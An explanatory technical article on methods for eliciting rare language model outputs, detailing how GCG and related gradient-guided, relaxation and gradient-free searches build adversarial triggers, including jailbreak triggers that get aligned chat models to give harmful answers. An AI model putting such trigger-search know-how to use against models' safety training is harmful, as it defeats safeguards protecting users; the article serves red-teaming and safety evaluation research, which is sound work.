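# Discrete adversarial attacks and soft prompt tuning as baselines for eliciting rare language model behaviours

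## Searching for an input that makes a model produce a given output

Discrete adversarial attacks and soft prompt tuning are two families of optimisation methods that search for an input that makes a language model produce a given output. Researchers use them when the output is so rare that ordinary prompting never produces it. Discrete attacks search over real text, token by token, and the standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Soft prompt tuning searches over lists of numbers that take the place of text in the model's input and need not match any text. Papers that propose a new way of eliciting rare behaviour usually compare it with one or both of these methods.

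Rare outputs matter because so many people use these models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the developer should expect about one harmful answer a day. A test on a few thousand prompts would almost certainly not produce one. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) also note that unexpected behaviour often appears only after widespread use. Their catalogue, *WeirdChat*, lists more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour found by automated methods.

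### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and a model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in a table. Its layers then transform these vectors, and the last step produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

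In a simplified example, only three words can follow the input "The cat sat on the". If the logits are 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon", the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives "mat". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it gives "moon" about one time in eleven. In both cases, the model adds the chosen token to the end of the input and repeats the calculation for the next one.

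Suppose the desired output is "moon". A natural loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, here about 2.4, which falls towards zero as "moon" becomes certain. The gradient of this loss with respect to the embedding of "cat" gives, for each number in the vector, the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. Moving the vector a small step in the direction that lowers the loss makes "moon" more likely, but the new vector is almost never the embedding of any token, so no typed word corresponds to it. Soft prompt tuning keeps the vector anyway, while discrete search has to end on real tokens and can use the gradient only to suggest which ones to try.

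### The search problem

The target model is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Let $x$ be an input and let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ be the target output, for now an exact string. The probability that the model continues $x$ with $y$ is a product of next-token probabilities, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

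The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a string gets longer. A ten-token string in which every token has a probability of one in ten has a probability of one in ten billion.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) states the problem as finding the input $x$ that maximizes $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a given output $y$. In practice, the search uses $\log p(y \mid x)$, which has its maximum at the same $x$ and turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Most methods in this field minimize the negative of this log probability, called the token-forcing loss.

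A low loss does not guarantee that the model will produce $y$. If $p(y \mid x)$ exceeds one half, every token of $y$ has more than half the probability at its position, so greedy decoding produces $y$. Below one half, a search can greatly reduce the loss and still leave one token of $y$ ranked second, and greedy decoding then departs from $y$ at that token. Experimenters therefore usually run the model on the final input and check its output.

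The searcher rarely controls the whole input. More often there is a fixed question or instruction, and the search fills in a short stretch of tokens before or after it. This stretch is the trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, an open-source framework for running such searches, give the general form, which in slightly altered notation is

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(a_i \oplus t \oplus b_i),\, y_i\big)$$

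Here $M$ is the target model, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the fixed text on either side of the trigger $t$, $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $T$ is the set of allowed triggers, for instance those of at most 20 tokens. The same trigger has to work in all $N$ contexts, or in just one if $N = 1$.

The set $T$ is too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are $128{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{102}$, possible 20-token triggers. A computer testing a billion triggers a second since the Big Bang would have tested roughly $10^{26}$ of them. No practical method can guarantee that the trigger it returns is the best one.

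An exact string can also be elicited by simply asking the model to repeat it. Li and colleagues give the harmless target "over the lazy dog", which a model will produce either when asked to repeat those four words or when given "The quick brown fox jumps". Both inputs score well on $\log p(y \mid x)$, but the request to repeat shows only that the model can copy. Whether that request counts as a solution depends on what the experimenter put in $T$, and two papers that use the same target strings can differ on this.

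Most behaviour that people worry about has no fixed wording, so a wider version of the problem replaces the string with a written criterion and a judge, usually another language model, that rates whether a response meets it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the criterion pairs the question of why veins appear blue with the answer that deoxygenated blood is the cause. The score for a candidate prompt is the log-probability that the judge assigns to that answer, given the target model's response to the prompt. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) defines both versions as the task of finding the allowed prompt that maximises a utility function of the continuation. If the utility is 1 for the exact string and 0 for everything else, its expected value is $p(y \mid x)$.

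Using a judge makes the problem more realistic but the search harder. The token-forcing loss has a gradient with respect to the input embeddings because the target string is known in advance. A judge scores text that the model has already decoded, and decoding selects discrete tokens, so the score has no gradient with respect to the input. Gradient methods usually avoid this problem by optimizing the input to produce a particular string, often the opening words of the desired response, in the hope that the model will then produce the rest.

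### Whether an input exists, whether it is natural, and how often the output occurs

A successful search shows that at least one input produces the output. It does not show whether anyone would plausibly write such an input or how often the output occurs in use, though people often read more into the result.

Suppose the target is the sentence "Seven lanterns voted for marmalade", and a search finds a scrambled string of 20 tokens that makes the model produce it. This shows that some input works, but there may be no natural input that does, if the rules forbid asking the model to repeat the sentence. How often the model produces the sentence depends on which inputs it receives. The sentence will effectively never appear in answers to questions for a bank's chatbot. Among uniformly random 20-token strings, the rate is one in $10^{102}$ if this trigger is the only one that works. In a set of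 dictation exercises that includes the sentence, it might be quite common.

Two theoretical results on whether such an input exists seem to conflict. In the first, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, can produce any output vectors if the input vectors can be chosen freely. A typical block of the network computes $g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalisation step whose output is bounded, so the added term is bounded too. To produce a desired output $v$, one needs an $x$ equal to $v - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side always lies inside a large enough ball, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some $x$ in the ball satisfies the equation. In a test on the small model GPT-2, plain gradient descent found suitable input vectors for all 45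 sentences and random word strings they tried.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that most long strings have no prompt that produces them. For prompts made of real tokens, a counting argument shows why. Greedy decoding gives one output per input, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 20-token triggers in a fixed context can yield at most $128{,}000^{20}$ different outputs. There are 128,000 times as many 21-token strings, so at least 127,999 out of every 128,000 have no 20-token trigger. Meyer and colleagues can extend the argument to freely chosen vectors because computers store numbers with finite precision. With a further assumption about how finely a model can distinguish inputs, they extend it to prompts of any length.

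The two theorems cover different set-ups. Jiang and Haghtalab let the searcher pick a fresh input vector at every position and read off the output there, with unlimited precision. They show that their guarantee fails in ordinary generation, where the model's own output becomes its next input. The counting result is the relevant one for a searcher who can only type text, but it applies mainly to long and mostly meaningless strings. Short targets are much easier. In early experiments, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen next token the most likely one. They succeeded at least 97% of the time for the token that really came next, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model already rated most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make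 some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These figures are lower bounds. Finding an input that produces the target output proves that one exists, but a search can fail simply because the optimiser was weak or stopped too early.

An optimised prompt can easily make a model produce a given short output, so the existence of a bad input is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily behaves. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, a January 2025 post, Irving, Bloom and Korbak describe a model that behaves well in one context and would behave badly in a related one, and they want a method that finds the second context. They concede that a model open to jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat its safety training, may always have some bad context even if it is not misbehaving in any interesting sense, and that it is hard to write a definition that excludes jailbreaks. One commenter suggested restricting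 the search to plausible inputs as measured by perplexity, a score that is low when a language model predicts a text well. The benchmark *ContextBench* partly addresses plausibility by grading methods on how fluent their inputs are as well as how strongly they elicit a behaviour. Fluency is a fairly rough stand-in for plausibility, since a grammatical paragraph can still be one that no user would send.

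The frequency of a behaviour can only be defined for a stated distribution of inputs. In the post introducing its paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, the Alignment Research Center defines it as the probability that $C(M(x)) = 1$, where $x$ is an input drawn from a distribution $D$, $M$ is the model, and $C$ is a yes-or-no test applied to the output. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that this probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, and their own estimates shifted substantially when they changed the distribution. They also point out that automated red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model fail, finds failures by moving towards prompts that work, and so loses the information about how probable those failures were.

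We can sometimes know how often a model produces an output without being able to find an input that produces it. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit hash, but the hashes behave like random numbers, so each has a frequency of about one in $2^{256}$.

Even when the input is fixed, the output can also depend on chance. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A claim that an output is rare therefore has to specify the decoding method as well as the inputs.

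### Why repeated sampling fails

The simplest way to find a rare output is to sample until it appears. If its probability is $p$, this takes $1/p$ draws on average (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *PosteriorBench*). A one-in-a-billion output therefore takes a billion draws on average, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about three billion.

Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, from a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, and cut every response off at 50 tokens. They chose 50 million so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times per prompt. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would appear an average of 0.05 times per prompt, so about 95% of the time the experimenter would not see it at all. Most groups could not sample even 50 million long responses from a large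 model.

Sampling is also inefficient because a failed sample gives no information about where to look next. Optimisation avoids this problem when the target is an exact string, because one pass through the model gives $p(y \mid x)$, however small. If changing one token raises the probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$, the search can keep that change and continue from there, long before any sample would contain the string. This advantage shrinks when a judge returns only yes or no, because nearly all early attempts then receive the same answer.

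### Baselines and levels of access

A baseline is an established method that researchers run on the same task as a new one, to see whether the new one adds anything. A new method that finds inputs for 60 out of 100 targets is no improvement if GCG finds 70 with the same amount of computing. Xun and colleagues studied the related problem of drawing realistic samples of a rare behaviour. They tested five published training methods against ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, and none was clearly better. Most of the original papers had not made that comparison. Discrete search has a similar problem, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif. Papers keep reporting that new variants outperform others, but each uses different models, settings and extra tricks, so it is unclear how much the search algorithm itself contributes.

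Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. GCG needs gradients, and soft prompt tuning needs both gradients and the ability to feed in arbitrary vectors, so both are restricted to models whose weights the experimenter has. If an interface returns the probabilities of output tokens but no gradients, the searcher can still compute or estimate a loss, change the trigger at random and keep the changes that lower it. Ben-Tov and Sharif list random search and genetic algorithms among the methods that work this way. If the interface returns only text, the searcher has to judge finished responses. A second language model can propose prompts and revise them based on the replies. Eshra and colleagues instead build prompts from the embeddings of a separate open model, which let them study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through prompts and responses alone.

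When a gradient method outperforms a text-only method, the reason may be its access to gradients more than a better search. Matching GCG without that access is harder, and a text-only method can also run on commercial models that GCG cannot attack directly. The usual workaround is to optimise a trigger on an open model and try it on the closed one, but if the trigger fails, the cause could be either a poor search or poor transfer between the models.

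## How gradient-guided search over tokens works

A 20-token trigger from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 2.56 million neighbours, meaning triggers that differ from it in exactly one token. Testing every neighbour to find the best one would take that many runs of the model. Gradient-guided search instead estimates the effect of every swap from a single gradient, runs the model on a few hundred promising swaps, keeps one of them and repeats. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which swaps to test.

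### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) introduced the estimate to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. The estimate represents the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $x_i$, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works for entries between 0 and 1, so the loss $L$ has a derivative with respect to every entry, including those of tokens that are not in the trigger.

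Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. If the loss changed along a straight line between these two points, the effect of the swap would be

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}} = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two tokens and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The right-hand form follows from the chain rule, because an entry affects the loss only through the amount of its token's embedding that it adds. One forward pass, the model's ordinary calculation, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers, give $g_i$ at every position. A matrix multiplication then gives the estimates for all 2.56 million swaps.

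Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to raise the loss on the correct label. In one news story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's answer from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. They combined several changes using beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts at each stage instead of only one. On more than 90% of stories, this made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence.

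The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a token swap is usually a large one. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and the loss were $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 1, the estimated change is −2 and the real change is −1, so the estimate overstates the decrease but has the right sign. For a token at 3, the estimated change is −6, but the loss actually rises by 3. Because the estimate is linear, it predicts a larger decrease the farther the token is in this direction, even after the loss has started to rise, so it ranks the token at 3 ahead of the token at 1.

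The largest term that the estimate leaves out is generally $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$, where $d = e_b - e_a$ is the jump and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the jump makes this error about four times as large. Ordinary gradient descent can reduce the error by taking smaller steps, but a search over tokens has to move the full distance from one embedding to another. The estimate also assumes that every other token stays the same, so two swaps that each look good can be bad together.

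### From HotFlip to GCG

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for one trigger that works on many inputs. They started from a repeated word such as "the the the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs. At each position they used this gradient to list the tokens with the best estimated loss, then ran a beam search from left to right that scored each version of the trigger by its actual loss on the batch. Putting the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in embedding space and moves to the nearest token, but it converged more slowly.

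A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find out what models had learned. It studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text. At each step AutoPrompt works on one position of the trigger, lists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each and keeps the best. For sentiment analysis with RoBERTa, the best trigger was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. With it the model classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

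All of these methods search for an input with the output fixed in advance. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for both at once. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ that maximise

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The first term scores how well the pair shows the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. The second favours outputs the model would actually produce.

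HotFlip's estimate fails for output tokens. Changing an output token affects both its own probability, given the text before it, and the probabilities of the tokens after it. The gradient with respect to its embedding captures only the effect on later tokens, so this gradient is zero for the last output token. ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, since a single forward pass returns the probability of every possible token in that position. To estimate the effect on later tokens, it averages gradients taken with several random tokens in the position, because a single first-order estimate gets less accurate as the candidate's embedding gets further from the one where the gradient was taken.

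Jones and colleagues audited two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In one test, they used ARCA to search for a prompt that produced a given short output under greedy decoding. The prompt and the output could not share any tokens, which ruled out prompts that asked the model to copy the output. The outputs were toxic phrases of one to three tokens from online comments, and the names of the 100 US senators. For three-token phrases on GPT-2, counting only those that at least one method elicited, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. Because the output was fixed, the whole difference came from averaging the gradients, which is good evidence that the gradient at the current token often ranks the alternatives badly.

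For the senators, the success rates on GPT-2 were 72% and 58%, and some of the prompts exposed factual errors. For example, "Oklahoma Senator" produced John Cornyn, who represents Texas. When ARCA searched for outputs as well as prompts, it found harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions, and French and German prompts that the models continued in English. AutoPrompt found neither. Jones and colleagues first scored toxicity with a neural classifier, but the search returned non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic, so they switched to a simpler score, the sum of the individual tokens' toxicity.

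*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG later the same year. GCG went back to a fixed output and a single gradient. Its only change to AutoPrompt is that each step considers swaps at every position of the trigger instead of just one. With the same number of model runs per step, GCG produced the exact target string in 88% of cases on the open chat model Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt probably does worse because it commits each step to one position, even if no token there would help much.

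### One step of GCG

Ben-Tov and Sharif list the default settings as a 20-token trigger and 500 steps per run. Each step goes as follows.

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current trigger to get the gradient at each position.
2. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by estimated change in loss and list the 256 tokens with the largest estimated decrease. This gives a shortlist of $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ swaps.
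3. Make 512 copies of the trigger. In each copy, pick a position at random, pick one of its 256 listed tokens at random, and make that one swap.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact token-forcing loss of each.
5. Replace the current trigger with the copy that has the lowest loss.

A full run computes 256,000 exact losses, which take up most of the computing time. Each step tests a tenth of its shortlist, or about one in 5,000 of all possible swaps. The draw in step 3 is uniform, so the 256th token on a list is as likely to be tested as the first. The gradient determines only which tokens are on the list, and the search picks among the tested swaps by exact loss.

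In a small example with invented numbers, the target is "Seven lanterns voted for marmalade" and the trigger is "paper cold run", which gives a loss of 9.0. Each position in the trigger has two candidate replacement tokens, and the step tests four of the six possible swaps.

| Swap | Estimated change | Exact loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| cold → glow | −4.0 | 9.4 |
| paper → lamp | −3.1 | not tested |
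| run → vote | −2.6 | 8.1 |
| paper → jam | −2.0 | 7.2 |
| cold → toast | −1.2 | 8.8 |
| run → seven | −0.9 | not tested |

"Glow" has the lowest estimated loss, at 5.0, but its exact loss is 9.4, which is worse than before the swap. A search that relied on the estimate alone would have made this swap. GCG picks "jam", which ranks only fourth by estimate, and the next step starts from "jam cold run" with a new gradient. If AutoPrompt had been working on the second position, its best option would have been "toast", with a loss of 8.8. "Lamp" might have been better than "jam", but the random sample didn't include it.

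Zou and colleagues' algorithm, GCG, picks the best trigger in the batch without comparing it to the current one. If all four swaps had raised the loss, GCG would still have made the one that raised it least. Because the loss can rise between steps, the final trigger may not be the best of the run, so the program should record the best one it has seen.

To find a trigger that works in several contexts, GCG adds up the gradients and the losses over all of them. Zou and colleagues start with one context and add the next only when the trigger works in all the contexts added so far.

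### Later changes to the step

*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, started from 33 published methods that build on GCG or compete with it. Many of these published methods try to improve the shortlist, because the gradient at a single trigger is a noisy predictor of which swaps will help.

MAC adds momentum by ranking tokens with a running average of gradients, $m_s = \mu m_{s-1} + (1-\mu) g_s$, instead of the current gradient $g_s$ alone, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. A token that looks good at many successive triggers then ranks above one that looks good only once. The average is slightly out of date because it includes gradients from earlier triggers. TAO, another variant, scores candidates by the cosine similarity between the jump and the direction in which the loss falls. This removes the advantage that HotFlip's estimate gives to distant tokens.

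LSGM changes only the backward pass, so the exact losses are still correct. A transformer block adds its result to its input, as in $x + f(x)$, so gradients can flow back either through $f$ or directly along the addition. LSGM multiplies the part that comes through $f$ by a factor below 1, which is meant to make the gradient predict real swaps better. A related technique, LILA, adds a loss on the model's intermediate activations. *Claudini* calls this family I-GCG, but other papers use that name for a different method, which *Claudini* lists as MC-GCG.

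MC-GCG makes several swaps at once. It takes the best single swaps from the batch, combines them one by one and keeps the combination with the lowest loss. In the toy example it would test "jam" and "vote" together. When swaps don't interfere with each other, one step can make as much progress as several single-swap steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already applied many swaps at once after a single backward pass to generate training examples quickly. They tested their classifiers with the slower beam search because it was the stronger attack.

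PAL slightly changes how the search samples candidates, and it can take its gradients from a second, open model when the target model provides none. A version called RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, RAL did about as well as GCG, though PAL with real gradients did better than both. Much of GCG's success must therefore come from testing hundreds of swaps and keeping the best.

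An exact gradient may not be worth computing if a rough one is good enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the activations of a middle layer. The regression was fitted on data from earlier GCG runs, and the rest of GCG was unchanged. This version processed prompts roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast. On one benchmark, its success rate was 50.9% against 49.4% for ordinary GCG on Qwen2.5-3B, and 4.4% against 5.0% on the newer Qwen3-4B. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Suffixes of random tokens, with no search, succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B.

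Predicted gradients did worse in attacks that change the embeddings directly in a single step, without testing alternatives. The success rate of these attacks fell from 24.5% to 11.6% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 12.6% to 6.8% on Qwen3-4B. GCG can still work with a poor gradient because it uses exact losses to choose among candidates. The predictor also has to be retrained for each model and each kind of prompt and target. In one of the single-step experiments, the time saved made up for the training time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

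### Continuous relaxations that end in tokens

A continuous relaxation optimises vectors or mixtures of tokens by ordinary gradient descent, which can change the whole trigger at every step. It converts these into tokens during or after the search.

GBDA, which Jones and colleagues compared with ARCA, gives each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusts these distributions to improve the expected loss of triggers sampled from them. Sampling a token is a discrete choice with no gradient, so GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and applies a softmax to produce a mixture dominated by one token. At the end, GBDA takes the most probable token at each position.

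PGD also works with mixtures, but without the random draws. A position might hold 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. After each gradient step, PGD adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1, then adjusts them again to concentrate them on fewer tokens. ADC starts with weight spread over many tokens and makes the mixtures sparser as the search gets closer to the target.

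PEZ keeps an unconstrained vector for each position. At each step, it computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, so the gradient is always that of a real trigger, and applies it to the unconstrained vectors. A single small step rarely reaches another token, but these vectors can accumulate many small changes until the nearest token switches.

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise the embeddings themselves and wait until the end to choose tokens. Each embedding $e$ in the trigger follows the rule

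$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\left[\nabla_e L + \lambda\,(e - \bar{e})\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\bar{e}$ is the average of all token embeddings. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss. The second pulls the vector towards the region where most real embeddings lie, so that the final move to the nearest token is shorter. With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain gradient descent, which can end far from any token.

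Chacko and colleagues reported that their method was about a hundred times faster than GCG and, on Llama-2, produced harmful answers to 38% of requests, compared with GCG's 13.5%. However, when *Claudini* tested the method on making a model output exact strings of random tokens, it came second to last of 33 methods. A harmful answer can take many forms, so a trigger can lose some precision when it is converted to real tokens and still work, whereas an exact string has to be right at every token.

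### Search without gradients

If an interface returns the loss but no gradient, the simplest option is random search. From the current trigger $t_s$ it makes a random change to get a candidate $t'$, and sets

$$t_{s+1} = \begin{cases} t' & \text{if } L(t') < L(t_s) \\ t_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss can never rise, but many of the tests fail to lower it. If one in every 1,000 single swaps lowers the loss, a batch of 512 random swaps has about a 40% chance of including one. The changes also have to be small so that the search builds on the trigger it has already found. Ben-Tov and Sharif's minimal code example doesn't do this, because it draws 512 completely new triggers at each step.

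Genetic algorithms keep a population of triggers, combine parts of good ones, change a few tokens at random and drop the worst. Both approaches work with any score, including a judge's rating of the model's responses, because they only compare numbers.

Beam search builds the trigger one token at a time. BEAST, the best-known version, keeps a fixed number of partial triggers, extends each with several tokens sampled from the model's next-token probabilities, and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. Because the model supplies the tokens, the trigger reads more like ordinary text. However, BEAST may never sample a token that would work well but is unlikely to follow the preceding text, and it does not go back to change earlier tokens. The search also ends once the trigger is complete, so more compute helps only if one widens the beam or starts again.

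### Local optima

Searches that change one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, which is a trigger that no single swap improves even though a better trigger exists. Suppose the trigger "hot dog" has a loss of 3.0 and "ice cream" has a loss of 1.0, but "ice dog" and "hot cream" are both above 3.5. To get from "hot dog" to "ice cream", the search has to pass through a worse trigger. Random search never accepts a worse trigger, and GCG accepts one only when every other trigger in the batch is even worse. GCG may then swap back at the next step.

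*Claudini* tested search methods on a task that certainly had a good solution. The target was ten random tokens and the trigger had fifteen, enough to hold the target and a short instruction to repeat it. Yet none of the 33 published methods brought the average loss across five models close to zero. This solution is hard to reach by swapping one token at a time, because part of such an instruction may not lower the loss at all. One AI agent, running GPT-5.5, noticed that copying would work and put the target into the starting trigger. The researchers excluded that version because they wanted better search algorithms, not better starting points.

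The usual ways to escape a local optimum are to restart from different triggers or to perturb the current one. Iterated local search runs until progress stops, replaces a few tokens at random, searches again briefly and keeps the result if it is better. Another approach perturbs the trigger after a set number of steps without improvement. *Claudini*'s agents achieved most of their results by recombining published methods and tuning their settings, and their new ideas were mainly ways of escaping local optima.

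### Unreadable triggers and fluency penalties

The token-forcing loss does not reward readable text, and only a tiny minority of possible triggers are readable, so the search returns strings like "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". A string of odd tokens may also fail when someone types it in, because the tokenizer can split the same text into different tokens. Implementations of GCG therefore usually discard candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back.

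The standard way to get more natural triggers is to add a fluency penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}}(t) = L(t) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The sum measures how well a language model predicts each of the trigger's $m$ tokens from those before it. Jones and colleagues used a similar penalty with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and fixed the first words of some prompts, for example "She said". Even without the penalty, ARCA's prompts for GPT-J read more naturally than those for the smaller GPT-2.

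The right weight $\lambda$ is hard to know in advance. If it is too small, the trigger is still gibberish, and if it is too large, the trigger is fluent but does not elicit the target. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) avoids having to choose one value by keeping a population of triggers, each the best found so far for a different $\lambda$. At every step, it uses GCG's gradient method to propose swaps for each member, then scores the new triggers on both elicitation and fluency. A new trigger can replace any member that it beats at that member's $\lambda$. The resulting triggers range from effective but unreadable to fluent but weak. EPO changes the search as well as the objective, because a trigger found for one weight can become the starting point for another.

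### Dependence on one target string

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of a response, because any one target string a researcher writes may be less likely than other responses that would serve equally well. But if the request is for a poem about rain and the target is only "Sure", a trigger that changes the subject and asks for a joke also lowers the loss. Zou and colleagues got better results with an opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain".

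Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-2. A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger can force one particular sentence after every input. Instead, they optimised the trigger towards about thirty texts with similar content.

A better target string can improve GCG-style attacks more than a better loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested several published changes to these attacks one at a time, measuring how often each trigger worked on 100 new requests. Alternative losses brought no consistent gain. The median success rate rose by more than half when they replaced the usual target, a standard response opening, with an opening generated by a version of the same model that no longer refused.

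Even with a good target string, the ordinary loss can reward the wrong trigger. Suppose a target has three tokens, and one trigger gives them losses of 1, 1 and 1 while another gives 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8. Both add up to 3. With the second trigger the last token has a probability of only 6%, so greedy decoding will almost certainly miss it, while the first gives each token 37%, which may well be the highest at its position. Mellowmax loss can tell the two apart. For token losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ it is

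$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

This rises from near the average loss to near the largest loss as $\omega$ increases. With $\omega = 1$, the first trigger scores 1.0 and the second about 1.8, so the search ranks the first as better.

REINFORCE-style objectives do without a fixed string. They sample responses from the model and have a judge give each response $y$ a score $R(y)$. Unlike a single score, the average score has a gradient, because the trigger affects how likely each response is:

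$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid t)\right]$$

The search computes the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability and weights it by the response's score. This makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever their wording. GCG can use these weighted gradients to build its shortlist.

For rare behaviour, this has the same problem as repeated sampling. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the behaviour, 16 samples include an example about once in 60,000 steps, and the estimated gradient is zero in the other steps. The original REINFORCE version of GCG reduces this problem by adding a prepared response to the sampled ones, but the search then depends partly on the researcher's choice of wording again. *Claudini* replaced the judge with the share of target tokens that matched, used 16 ordinary samples and dropped the prepared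 response. This version ranked near the bottom on random strings, as one would expect when sampled text hardly ever matches any of the target's tokens.

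## How soft prompt tuning works and why its results are hard to turn into text

Soft prompt tuning doesn't require a trigger to consist of real tokens, so it can adjust the input vectors by ordinary gradient descent. The loss usually falls quickly, but replacing each vector with the nearest token usually makes the prompt stop working. The vectors can also hold so much information that eliciting a behaviour this way may reveal very little about the model.

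### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

Soft prompt tuning began as a way to adapt a model to a task with less storage than fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and so requires a separate copy of the model for every task. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a short set of vectors placed before the text. The model uses these vectors through attention, the mechanism that lets each position use information from earlier ones. They trained separate vectors for every layer, about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. With this prefix, GPT-2 turned tables of data, such as a café's name, price range and location, into sentences about as well as a fine-tuned copy did.

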